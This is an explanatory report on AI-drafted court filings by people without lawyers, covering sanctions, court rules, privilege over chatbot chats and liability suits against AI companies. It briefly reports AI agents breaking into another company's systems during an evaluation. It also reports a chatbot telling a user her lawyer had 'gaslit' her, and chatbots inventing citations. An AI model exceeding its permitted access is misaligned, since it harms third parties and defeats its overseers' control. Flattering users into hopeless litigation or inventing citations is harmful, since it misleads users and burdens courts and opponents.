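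Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants sanctions must first send the motion to the person who signed the filing and wait 21 days, during which the signer can avoid a penalty by withdrawing the filing. Without a request, a judge can also order the signer to explain why they should not face sanctions. A judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota did this in January 2025 in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, partly because the plaintiff had certified that no judicial officer had ever called him a frivolous litigant. The rule therefore covers doubtful statements of fact as well as fake citations, but not discovery requests and responses, which have their own rules.

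Under Rule 11, a judge may impose only the sanction needed to deter the same conduct in future, and can make the signer pay the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent has asked for sanctions. That limit may help explain why Brownfield's fine was so much lower than the school district's lawyers wanted. Brownfield asked a district judge to cancel the fine, arguing that courts owe people without lawyers more leniency. The request failed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law. Before he was fined, he had completed a certificate program on AI hallucination and ethics that cost $1,800, more than three times the fine.

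In August 2025, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou noticed error-filled citations in a filing by Paul Kimmel, a self-represented defendant in Western Michigan, and told him to verify his citations in future. He kept submitting misleading papers, and in December she sanctioned him $2,900. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025) reproduces her decision.

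Judges can also choose penalties that do not depend on what a litigant can afford. In one Colorado case, a magistrate judge recommended striking the plaintiffs' problematic filings and requiring them to attach a detailed certification of their citations to any later filing. The district judge agreed in December 2025, according to *AI sanction cases archive* (2025). These penalties seem better suited than a fine to someone with little money, and they deal directly with the failure to check citations.

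Fines of this size probably deter few people. If judges report invented material in about four of every thousand cases without a lawyer, a $2,900 fine averages about $12 per case, and a $500 fine $2. The risk is much higher for someone who checks nothing. But a person who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases can't weigh that risk, and would benefit more from a warning before filing than from a fine afterward.

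The judiciary keeps no national count of these penalties. The Administrative Office of the US Courts told Grassley that it knew of AI incidents only anecdotally, and that it collects figures on sanctions against lawyers only for bankruptcy courts.

### Warnings, disclosure rules and bans

Many of the warnings come in standing orders, which are general rules that a court or a single judge sets for all the cases before them. The mildest orders only remind people of duties they already have. The Middle District of Georgia, for example, cautions people without lawyers that it can sanction inaccurate filings and those that "harass, cause unnecessary delay, or needlessly increase the cost of litigation", according to O'Neal's *Pro Se Filings On the Rise with AI, LLM Support*. This wording closely follows Rule 11, but the reminder is still useful because few laypeople have read that rule.

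The Northern District of Texas goes further and requires anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. Disclosure gives the judge a reason to check the citations, but it could also lead the judge to distrust the whole brief, including the parts the litigant wrote, which gives litigants a reason not to disclose.

The Eastern District of Texas instead requires people to check what the AI produced. Its rule originally applied to self-represented litigants, and the court now plans to extend it to "all litigants", according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The court said it had seen a growing number of filings with unchecked AI-generated material, and that lawyers now rely on these tools too. Lawyers are responsible for about 40% of reported US cases of invented citations, so a rule that covered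 only people without lawyers would miss much of the problem. Pennsylvania's state courts are considering their own verification rule, according to Couloumbis (2026) in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*.

One judge in the Northern District of Ohio forbids any use of AI in the cases before him, according to O'Neal. A total ban is hard to enforce without reliable proof of AI use. The judge would mostly catch people whose fabricated citations already broke Rule 11, while honest litigants would give up a useful tool. A ban also has to define AI, which is difficult now that ordinary search engines and word processors include it.

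Some courts, including the Eastern District of Virginia, have no standing order on AI in filings. Neither the district nor any of its individual judges has issued one, and its Alexandria division does not plan to, according to Baker Botts. Judge Leonie Brinkema told a lawyers' association there in June 2026 that anyone who cites nonexistent cases should still expect sanctions.

Shah and Levy state that most federal districts, meaning at least 48 of the 94, require lawyers to certify their use of AI. The evidence for this is thin. The examples above range from no rule to a ban, and none is a district-wide requirement for lawyers to file a certificate. A few examples can't establish a national proportion, but the official record doesn't show whether the claim is true either. In October 2025, the judiciary's AI task force was still only considering a website where courts could share their local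 AI rules. Bloomberg Law reports more cautiously that some courts prohibit AI and others require certification.

The variety of rules is a burden on people without lawyers. The Zhongs sued universities in four states, so they had to find out what each court and judge allowed.

### Donald Sauve and the shredding order

Sanctions and standing orders deal mainly with what a filing contains. A judge can also restrict future filings by someone who files too much.

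Donald Sauve, the Minnesota man who wrote his filings by hand and then with ChatGPT and Claude, was 69 and trying to get back into his former home, according to Financial Radars. He added 50 papers to his second complaint, including what he called a "case law synthesis". TechSpot points out that before the court could dismiss the case, someone had to read every paper, and a clerk had to caption it and enter it on the docket. Patrick Schiltz, the chief judge of Minnesota's federal court, then ordered that any further filings be "shredded without any additional notice".

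Law360 Pulse quotes Schiltz's rebuke in dismissing a self-represented suit: "A litigant cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". The article doesn't name the plaintiff, but Financial Radars reports much the same warning from Sauve's case. Schiltz objected to the volume of paper and the work of finding a claim in it, and would presumably have objected even if Sauve had written every page without AI.

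Federal judges can restrict a litigant under the All Writs Act, a law of 1789 that lets courts issue the orders they need to protect their work, and under their general power to manage cases. The Constitution protects access to the courts but gives nobody a right to bring frivolous cases. Appeals courts have tried to reconcile these two principles by setting conditions. In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, required a judge to do four things before restricting someone's future filings:

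1. Give the person notice and a chance to object.
2. Compile a record of the filings that justify the order.
3. Find that those filings were frivolous or harassing.
4. Write the order narrowly enough to fit the problem.

A total ban is especially hard to defend. In *Procup v. Strickland* (1986), a Florida judge had barred a prisoner who filed many lawsuits from bringing any more unless a lawyer submitted them. The Eleventh Circuit found this too broad because a prisoner who could not get a lawyer could not sue even over a genuine wrong. Neither decision binds Minnesota, which is in the Eighth Circuit. That court also accepts only reasonable restrictions, although in *In re Tyler* (1988) it approved limiting a habitual litigant to one complaint a month.

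Judges often require vexatious litigants to get permission before each new filing. North Dakota Courts' *Roster of Vexatious Litigants* (2026) includes a state example, Mark Rath. In 2021 a judge barred him from filing anything in the state's courts as a self-represented party without a judge's permission. The state supreme court vacated that order a year later and soon issued its own, so a restriction can fail on review even if it allows filing with permission.

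Whether Schiltz's order stays within these limits depends on what it covers. Refusing more papers in a closed case is much easier to justify than refusing a new lawsuit, because Sauve's claims in the closed case were over. But a losing plaintiff still has the right to appeal and normally files the notice of appeal with the trial court's clerk, so shredding that notice would interfere with the right. A narrower order would exempt notices of appeal and let a judge read requests for permission to file anything else.

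Orders like this can save a court a lot of work on one case, but they can't do much about the overall increase. A judge has to issue them individually, after a person has built up a record of abuse, and most of the AI-like complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study came from apparent newcomers. Clerks can't screen out these complaints either, because the federal rules forbid them to refuse a filing solely because of its form.

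### Who can see a litigant's chats

A plaintiff may tell a chatbot things they would leave out of a complaint, such as doubts about whether their firing was discriminatory. Defense lawyers have started asking for these conversations. Schwanda Rountree, a lawyer who represents workers, told Bloomberg Law that a plaintiff's first account of a dispute could be damaging if it differs from the later pleadings.

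Two legal protections might keep the chats private. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work product doctrine limits the other side's access to materials that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In civil cases, the doctrine comes mainly from Rule 26(b)(3), which protects documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative". Sharing a communication with almost any outsider generally ends the privilege, but work product usually stays protected unless it goes to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it on.

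#### The Michigan ruling

In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment case after her lawyers withdrew, and had used ChatGPT to prepare it. The companies she was suing asked for everything about her use of AI tools. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request on 10 February. It had come 18 days after the discovery deadline, which was enough to deny it, but he also rejected it on the merits because the material was at best marginally relevant and Warner could claim work product protection without a lawyer.

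The companies argued that Warner had given up any protection by sharing her thoughts with ChatGPT. They cited no case in support, only a Law360 article that posed rhetorical questions. Patti rejected this, writing that chatbots "are tools, not persons", that typing into one does not put the material in an opponent's hands, and that the companies' "preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate". In the same order, he let the companies withhold their internal investigation reports from Warner.

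#### The New York ruling

On the same day, Judge Jed Rakoff reached the opposite result in a criminal case, and he explained why a week later. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, is a former executive whom prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He had lawyers, but once he knew he was under investigation, he used Claude on his own initiative to outline possible defenses. FBI agents found about 31 of the resulting documents when they searched his home.

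In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that the privilege did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy informed users that the company could train on their conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He found it harder to decide whether Heppner had sought legal advice, since Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But they had not told him to use Claude, and when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer. That answer is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, because prosecutors obtained it themselves.

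Rakoff rejected the work product claim because, in his view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had neither requested nor shaped the documents. He left open whether a client who used Claude at a lawyer's direction would be protected.

#### The Colorado ruling

In March, Magistrate Judge Maritza Braswell, who finds AI-drafted motions quicker to read, had both rulings to consider. Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing his former employer for discrimination. The employer wanted to know which AI tool he used and to stop him from uploading its confidential documents.

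Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, held that Morgan's work with AI could qualify as work product. Rule 26(b)(3) refers to a party, not only a lawyer, and the committee that amended it in 1970 deliberately extended protection to materials that parties prepare themselves. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas a self-represented litigant is both the party and the advocate.

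Braswell also disagreed that a company's access to the chats ends all privacy. Google can access Gmail messages, but few people would say that Gmail users have given up every claim to confidentiality. In her view, chatbot conversations arguably deserve more protection than email because companies design chatbots to encourage users to speak candidly.

Kim summarizes the decision as keeping a self-represented person's chatbot use off limits, but Morgan lost on two points. He had to name any tool he had given confidential material, because he had not shown how naming it would reveal his strategy. He also could not upload such material in future unless the contract barred the provider from training on his inputs or sharing them beyond what the service needed, and allowed him to delete them. Braswell acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap chatbots and put people without lawyers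 at a disadvantage, so she warned both sides against marking too many documents confidential.

Another judge later imposed a similar restriction on all discovery material in one case, allowing only secure tools that keep data in a closed system, according to *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026). Everlaw, which published the article, sells AI tools for handling such documents. These restrictions may matter more in practice than the dispute over privilege, because a large law firm can pay for a tool that complies, while a self-represented plaintiff may have to read thousands of pages without one.

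#### How deep the split is

The judges' results are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. Both judges who considered a civil plaintiff without a lawyer protected the plaintiff's AI work, while Rakoff denied protection to a criminal defendant who had lawyers. But he also rejected an earlier New York decision, *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), which had protected materials that a civil plaintiff prepared without a lawyer's direction. If the doctrine protects only lawyers' thinking, it gives no protection to a person without a lawyer. Braswell's reading is stronger for civil cases because it follows the words of the rule.

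The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the New York ruling on privilege but describes Heppner as having waived work product protection. Rakoff held that the documents never qualified for it. The difference matters to litigants because a finding of waiver would suggest that using a public chatbot is enough to lose the protection.

No appeals court appears to have reviewed any of the three rulings, and none of them binds other judges. Courts have remained divided since, according to Kim. Even where courts follow the Michigan and Colorado view, it protects the conversation but not the facts in it. Warner could keep her chats private and still have to testify about what her employer did. Opponents can also obtain some work product by showing that they have a substantial need for it and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent.

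### Judges' own use of AI

Two federal judges have also issued orders full of errors after using AI in the drafting, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance*. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so a party who finds an invented case in an order can only appeal or ask for a correction.

On 31 July 2025 a judiciary task force sent interim guidance on AI to all federal judges and their staff. Shah and Levy write that it bars judges from drafting opinions with AI, but Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts, described it to Grassley as general suggestions that allow judges and staff to use AI and experiment with it. The task force cautioned against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and recommended "extreme caution" on novel legal questions. It also told users to verify all AI output and consider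 whether to disclose that they used AI.

Conrad did not mention a ban on drafting with AI, and the advice to verify AI output and consider disclosing it would make little sense if judges could not use AI. The distinction is between deciding a case and writing up the decision, although a judge who lets a chatbot write the reasons may end up letting it shape the result. Individual courts can be stricter, since the task force encouraged them to define which tasks their staff may use AI for. Shah and Levy's statement would be accurate if it said that judges should not let AI decide cases.

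### Changes to the federal rules

The main federal rule proposals on AI concern evidence at trial, not complaints. Proposed Rule 707 would have courts test the reliability of AI output offered as evidence without an expert witness, much as they test an expert's opinion. A second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. The judiciary published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, but in May 2026 the responsible committee put off action while it studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and planned a symposium, according to Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026). The committee scheduled the symposium for October to ask whether either rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

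Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials have since moved closer to shelving the project. Lawyers and judges worry about the burden on litigators, technology that changes faster than the rules can, and how to define AI. A national rule on AI-written filings would face the same problems. In October 2025 the civil rules committee had no AI proposal pending, and Conrad told Grassley that it might take up the issue if existing procedures proved inadequate.

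A proposal that doesn't mention AI could affect self-represented plaintiffs much more. In June 2026 the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) unanimously approved publishing amendments that would give people without lawyers wider access to electronic filing. The version for appeals courts, which closely resembles the others, would let them use the court's electronic system by default. A court could set reasonable conditions, but it could bar everyone without a lawyer only if it allowed reasonable exceptions or offered another way to file electronically.

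The amendments would also end the duty to send separate paper copies to opponents who already receive electronic notices. Clerks would have fewer papers to scan, and plaintiffs would save on printing and postage. But each trip to the courthouse is a small obstacle to filing, and without it someone like Sauve could submit 50 documents from home. The power to set conditions would matter more, because a judge could withdraw electronic access from a person who abused it and still accept their papers by mail.

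After public comment, the advisory committees can revise, approve or withdraw the proposal, according to US Courts' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026). To take effect, it must then pass the rules committee again, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. On the usual timetable, a rule published in August 2026 could not apply before December 2028.

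## Access to justice or overloaded courts

Like wider electronic filing, AI drafting makes it easier to bring both good and bad claims. Its defenders are thinking of people with valid claims who could never afford to bring them, while those who worry about overload are concerned for the judges and opponents who must deal with the new plaintiffs' filings. Jason Tashea, in the response that Georgetown Law published, objects to treating people without lawyers as the problem.

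### The case for easier access

Many valid claims are worth less than a lawyer would cost. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, puts the average lawyer's rate at $292 an hour. At that rate, 17 hours of work would use up a $5,000 claim, so a worker owed that much in wages would have little reason to hire a lawyer by the hour even if she were certain to win. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, therefore argues that chatbots should be compared with what people would otherwise do, which is often nothing.

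Price is only one of the obstacles to suing. Before suing, people have to recognize that something harmed them, decide who is responsible and see that the law might offer a remedy. Legal scholars call these steps naming, blaming and claiming, and most potential claims never get through all three, especially among poorer people. A tenant who asks a chatbot about mold on the bedroom wall can complete them in one conversation. But a chatbot inclined to agree with its user can also lead someone through the same steps to a baseless claim.

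Supporters of access also value the hearing itself. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and found that people accept an unfavorable decision more readily if they think the process was fair. A plaintiff who loses after a judge has considered her account may feel differently about the courts from someone who could never bring a case. But judges decide most of these cases on paper, often before the defendant has answered, and a plaintiff who receives a two-page dismissal may not feel she has been heard.

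The last argument for access is that if people without lawyers succeed as often as before and twice as many sue, twice as many will succeed. Early settlements did roughly double, but each additional one came with two or three additional dismissals. Whether the extra settlements justify the extra dismissals depends on how many of the settlements went to people with valid claims.

### The case that courts will be overloaded

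Shah and Levy open their paper with the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*. In February 2023 it received five times its usual number of submissions, mostly because of language models, and temporarily stopped accepting stories. Its editor, Neil Clarke, compared the result to "a room of screaming toddlers" drowning out the writers he wanted to hear.

A magazine can hire editors or close its inbox, but federal courts cannot refuse cases wholesale, and only Congress can create more district judgeships. It last expanded them comprehensively in 1990. By Arbel's figures, about 120 million legal problems go unresolved in the United States each year. If one in a thousand became a federal lawsuit, the courts would receive 120,000 more cases, nearly three times the number of pro se cases in FY2025.

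The comparison with *Clarkesworld* holds for the volume of submissions but not for their value. Clarke needed a few good stories and owed the other writers nothing, whereas a judge must decide every valid claim, however dull or badly written. A chatbot's story is also no use to a magazine that wants human fiction, but a complaint written by a chatbot may still accurately describe how someone lost their job.

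Arbel likens the effort of drafting, Cohen-Sasson's "friction filter", to proof of work, the system by which Bitcoin requires computers to do a lot of computation before they can add to its records. People usually know something about their own case that the judge doesn't, and someone who suspects their claim is weak is less willing to spend three weekends writing it up. Once a chatbot can turn a vague grievance into a detailed complaint in minutes, the judge can no longer infer from the complaint's length and polish how seriously the plaintiff takes the claim. The chatbot may also invent facts that make the claim look more plausible.

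Plaintiffs also don't pay for the work they cause. A filing that takes ten minutes to produce can take a defense lawyer a day to answer, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns businesses to expect more frivolous or defective suits. Shah and Levy worry most about federal agencies, whose opponents can now file more cheaply while, they assume, the agencies' own costs stay the same. That assumption is doubtful, since government lawyers can use AI too. In Vermont, the immigration service could end most of the cases against it by making the decisions it had delayed.

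### Tashea's objection to "burden"

Tashea is skeptical of legal technology, and argued before the MIT-USC study appeared that there was little evidence it helps people. In Georgetown Law, he objects to the study's description of self-represented cases as a burden. He argues that people turn to chatbots because they cannot get a lawyer, and that calling their cases a burden blames them for a shortage they did not create.

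He adds that the description places too little blame on companies. Filings by parties with lawyers rose by nearly 8% between 2020 and 2025. In state courts, a handful of companies bring most of the predatory debt collection suits. They aim to win by default, which happens when the defendant never responds and the court rules for the company without testing its claim. Tashea fears that AI will let these companies file even more suits.

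Shah and Levy could reply that they are measuring work that judges have to do, whoever is to blame for it. Debt collection suits in state courts also don't affect their federal figures. But calling plaintiffs the burden makes restricting them seem the natural remedy, whereas calling the shortage of legal help the burden makes it seem natural to provide more.

Bulk debt suits are also a problem for the friction argument. A company that sues thousands of people can reuse one template, so drafting hardly slows it down. The remaining friction has mainly protected people with very small debts. Suppose a company collects $150 from an average default judgment, pays a $60 court fee and spends $100 preparing each case. It would lose $10 per suit, so it doesn't sue. If AI cuts the preparation cost to $10, the company makes $80 per suit, or $800,000 from 10,000 debtors.

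AI could also help those debtors, because they lose by default only when they don't answer the lawsuit, and a chatbot can write an answer. The law professors Nora Freeman Engstrom and David Freeman Engstrom have argued that companies automate their lawsuits while individuals barely use legal technology. Arbel thinks this may be changing. If he is right, companies would win fewer cases by default, and state courts would have many more contested cases to decide.

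### Where the positions part

Advocates of access and skeptics could accept all the numbers so far and still disagree about whether the additional claims deserve a court's time. By Arbel's calculation, only about 3.6% of the discrimination complaints that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission leaves unresolved become lawsuits. If chatbots doubled that rate, more than 92% of the complaints would still not reach court. The dispute is over whether the thousands of people behind those complaints are wronged workers or people who sensibly let the matter drop. Court statistics can't settle this because they record how cases ended, not what the employer did.

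They also disagree about whom the effort of drafting kept out. A person who weighs only the money will sue if:

chance of winning × amount at stake > cost of the effort

Suppose two people each have $10,000 at stake. One has a 40% chance of winning, so her claim is worth $4,000. Because she works two jobs and struggles with written English, drafting a complaint would take her $5,000 worth of effort. The other has a 10% chance, so his claim is worth $1,000, but he is retired and drafting would take him only $500 worth of effort. Without AI, he sues and she doesn't. If drafting took each of them $2,000 worth of effort, she would sue and he wouldn't. If a chatbot reduced that to $300, both would sue.

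The effort of filing therefore screens claims by merit only if filing is about equally hard for everyone. Otherwise it screens out people with fewer resources. It also keeps out strong claims for small sums, and it does little to stop people who misjudge their chances. Sauve, for example, wrote his first complaint by hand. Outcomes have barely changed among cases that end early, which also suggests that effort was a poor filter for merit.

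Some screening is unavoidable, and the burden can fall on plaintiffs through fees and strict pleading rules, on defendants who have to answer weak claims, or on taxpayers who fund judges to read everything. Arbel argues that courts tend to shift the burden to plaintiffs without openly deciding to. He compares legal rules to a thermostat that judges turn down when the caseload gets too high, and cites evidence that *Twombly* and *Iqbal* mainly affected plaintiffs without lawyers. Tightening the rules again would hurt the same people, and might not work, because a chatbot can produce whatever extra detail the courts demand.

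### AI assistance for judges and clerks

Arbel would rather increase the courts' capacity, but he doubts that money alone can do it. Legal aid costs roughly $2.7 billion a year and the federal courts cost $9.4 billion, so even giving the courts the entire legal aid budget would raise their budget by less than 30%.

Arbel's alternative is to give judges and clerks AI tools for reading. These tools could summarize a document by quoting its key passages or by restating it in fewer words. A judge could also ask a tool questions about a filing. For a 100-page complaint, she might ask for every passage that describes something the defendant did, with page numbers, and read those first. She would remain responsible for the decision, as she is when a law clerk writes her a memo. Arbel considers fully automated judging a distraction from these more routine uses.

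Shah and Levy also want judges to use AI more, and recommend relaxing what they believe is a ban on using it to draft opinions. The judiciary's interim guidance is looser than they think, so courts could try much of this now.

The main objection is that a summary can leave out an essential fact. The one fact that makes a layperson's claim plausible may be on page 60, between two irrelevant complaints. If the summary omits it, a judge who reads only the summary won't know. The people who write worst, whom judges are supposed to read most generously, would suffer most. Before relying on these tools, courts could measure the risk by summarizing old complaints that survived a motion to dismiss and counting how often the summary omitted a fact the judge had relied on. Confidential filings are an easier problem, since a court can run the software on its own computers.

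### Magistrate judges or a new lower court

Shah and Levy's other suggestion is to send simple cases to magistrate judges, or to a new court that would sort the simplest ones mostly with AI. District judges appoint magistrate judges for eight-year terms, and the judiciary can add more without waiting for new judgeships if Congress provides the money. The supply of judges is therefore less fixed than Shah and Levy suggest.

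But a magistrate judge can give final judgment in a civil case only if both sides consent. Otherwise, on a motion to dismiss, the magistrate judge writes a recommendation, and a district judge must decide afresh any part that a party objects to. A chatbot can write those objections in minutes, so district judges would save less time. Courts would also need a different definition of "simple", since Shah and Levy's includes antitrust and medical malpractice cases.

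A new court would require an act of Congress, and its designers would have to choose how many valid claims they were willing to lose. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases have merit and the software sorts 90% of each kind correctly. It would reject 810 weak cases and 10 good ones. Judges would receive the remaining 90 good cases and 90 weak ones, 82% fewer than before. A right to human review of each rejection would protect the ten people with valid claims, but many of the 810 with weak ones would use it too.

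The objection in principle is that this creates a second tier of justice, where people who can't afford lawyers would get software instead of the access to a federal judge that people with lawyers would keep.

### Better forms and court-provided tools

A court could offer its own chatbot or guided interview that asks plaintiffs for the facts the law requires. In a lawsuit over a firing, it might ask who decided to fire the plaintiff, when, and what that person said. A general chatbot may never ask for those facts. The tool could also ask where each party lives and how much money is in dispute, so that someone whose case belongs in state court would find out before paying the federal filing fee.

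This remedy appeals to both sides because it could improve good complaints and discourage some bad ones. But a court has to stay neutral. Its staff may explain procedure but not advise a party, and a tool that suggests a legal claim, or tells someone that the deadline has passed, comes close to giving advice. A mistake would also be worse coming from the court, because the plaintiff would have good reason to trust it. Mitchell Levy found that court services made no visible difference to win rates, which suggests the results would be modest, although the services he studied were mostly handbooks, forms and staff.

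### Who may give legal help

A friend who drafts someone's complaint could be breaking the law. Every state requires a license to practice law, and the exception for people who represent themselves doesn't cover unlicensed helpers.

Some states once had much looser rules on who could practice law. An 1842 New Hampshire statute let any citizen over 21 do so, and Indiana's 1851 constitution let every voter, according to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its supreme court rejected a paper signed by an unlicensed agent and explained that the law protected litigants from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917, after companies began competing with lawyers for routine legal work, Illinois also banned corporations from providing legal services. Licensing therefore protects clients from bad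 advice and lawyers from competition, and people who want to loosen it tend to stress the second effect.

Some states have started to let people who aren't lawyers do some legal work. Arizona licenses paraprofessionals to represent clients in some family and minor civil cases. In New York, a nonprofit called Upsolve wanted to train nonlawyers to help defendants fill in the state's form for answering a debt suit. A federal judge's order protected the program from prosecution in 2022, but an appeals court overturned the order in September 2025 and told the judge to apply a free speech test that is easier for the state to meet.

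Human helpers could tell people that they have no case, which chatbots often fail to do. The usual objection to unlicensed helpers is that a client who gets bad advice may have no insurer to claim against and no bar association to complain to. Training and registration would reduce that risk, but would also somewhat reduce the number of helpers. The cases in the MIT-USC study are in federal courts, which decide who may appear before them, so a state that lets more people give legal advice still cannot let them argue these cases in court.

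### Making AI companies liable

If a chatbot encourages a hopeless lawsuit, its maker could be required to pay for the consequences. The insurer Nippon Life is seeking such a payment in a suit it filed in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, as Pierga (2026) recounts in *GPT, Esquire*.

#### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

According to the insurer, Graciela Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he reminded her that she couldn't. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and its answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

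She then filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. After the court refused to reopen the case, she brought a new one. Kalish puts the total at more than 60 filings, with at least one invented citation among them.

Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, practicing law without a license, and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation (about $5,000 per filing) and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

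In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practice law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The company describes ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice, but also as a system that predicts words and therefore can't know about a contract or intend to disrupt it. Kalish thinks these descriptions are incompatible, but both can be true, because a book of legal forms is also useful without intending anything.

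Nippon Life's better reply is that it sued the company, not the chatbot. It argues that OpenAI is responsible for how it trained ChatGPT and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Under Illinois law, a company interferes with a contract only if it knows about the contract and intentionally causes someone to break it. Automated scanning for misuse is far from proof that anyone at OpenAI knew about one disability settlement.

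The insurer has also cited OpenAI's account of an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and willing to go to extreme lengths to reach it, which is hard to reconcile with its description of ChatGPT as a word predictor. The incident is less informative about ChatGPT's conversation with Dela Torre, because she chose the goal in that conversation.

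The licensing claim doesn't depend on intent in the same way, so it may matter more for future cases. Nippon Life brought it under Illinois's older statute, which legislators wrote for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law. Kalish finds this odd because the 1917 law is the obvious fit for a company. If Nippon Life loses on this claim, it will still be unclear whether the 1917 law covers chatbots.

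Dela Torre wanted to reopen her case before she consulted ChatGPT, and she might have done so without it, though probably not with 60 filings. The motion to dismiss was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled on it by early December.

#### What liability would do to access

A company that can be sued over bad legal help, and earns nothing extra from good legal help, has a strong reason to stop offering any. If one in 1,000 people who drafted court papers with a chatbot caused losses of $300,000, full liability would cost the company an average of $300 per user, more than a year of a $20 monthly subscription. The company might respond by building better warnings or by refusing to write complaints. Refusing would benefit Nippon Life and some users with hopeless cases, but people with valid claims would also lose the help. Narrower liability, for false claims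 of expertise or for telling users that a signed release doesn't bind them, would put less pressure on companies to withdraw useful help.

#### The New York bill

The original version of New York's S7263 would make companies liable for "substantive" chatbot advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Injured people could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was willful. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would not be a defense. The bill covers companies that own, run or deploy a chatbot, but not those that only license the underlying model to others.

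The official title refers to chatbots "impersonating" professionals, but a chatbot could break this rule without claiming to be a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) makes this its main objection, and argues that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. A chatbot that explains the deadline for a discrimination suit is giving information, but it may be giving advice if it tells a user that her own deadline is next Tuesday, which is far more useful to her.

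Senators amended the bill on 26 May 2026. The new version, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), changes several definitions, including which professions the bill covers. The last Senate action listed in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) is a transfer on 5 June to the Rules Committee, where the bill had stalled in June 2025. The Assembly's version had reached the stage before a final vote. If the two houses don't pass the bill before the session ends on 31 December 2026, its sponsors will have to start again.

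#### Bills in Congress

The CHATBOT Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in March 2026, is narrower. Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chatbots from Impersonating Doctors, Lawyers* (2026) describes two separate bans, one on implying that a chatbot has a professional license and one on implying that a licensed human has checked its output. But U.S. House of Representatives' *Curbing Harmful AI Tools By Offering Transparency Act* (2026) joins the two with "and", so a company might have to do both to break the law. The act might then not cover a chatbot that called itself a lawyer but made clear that no human was involved.

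The act exempts general information and procedural guidance that isn't specific to the user. Anyone injured by a violation could recover their losses or up to $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the award for deliberate violations. Users might be able to sue, and so might their opponents, such as Nippon Life. But the act would rarely apply to the cases in the MIT-USC study, because people who sue with ChatGPT generally know they are using software.

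The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would let people bring product liability claims in federal court when an AI system harms them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Another Senate bill, the RISE Act, would instead protect some developers from civil liability if they met certain conditions. Neither these bills nor the CHATBOT Act had advanced beyond introduction by 3 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The KIDS Act, which passed the House in June, includes rules on chatbots and professional advice, but only for minors.

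In October a House Democrat circulated another draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Each of these proposals will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
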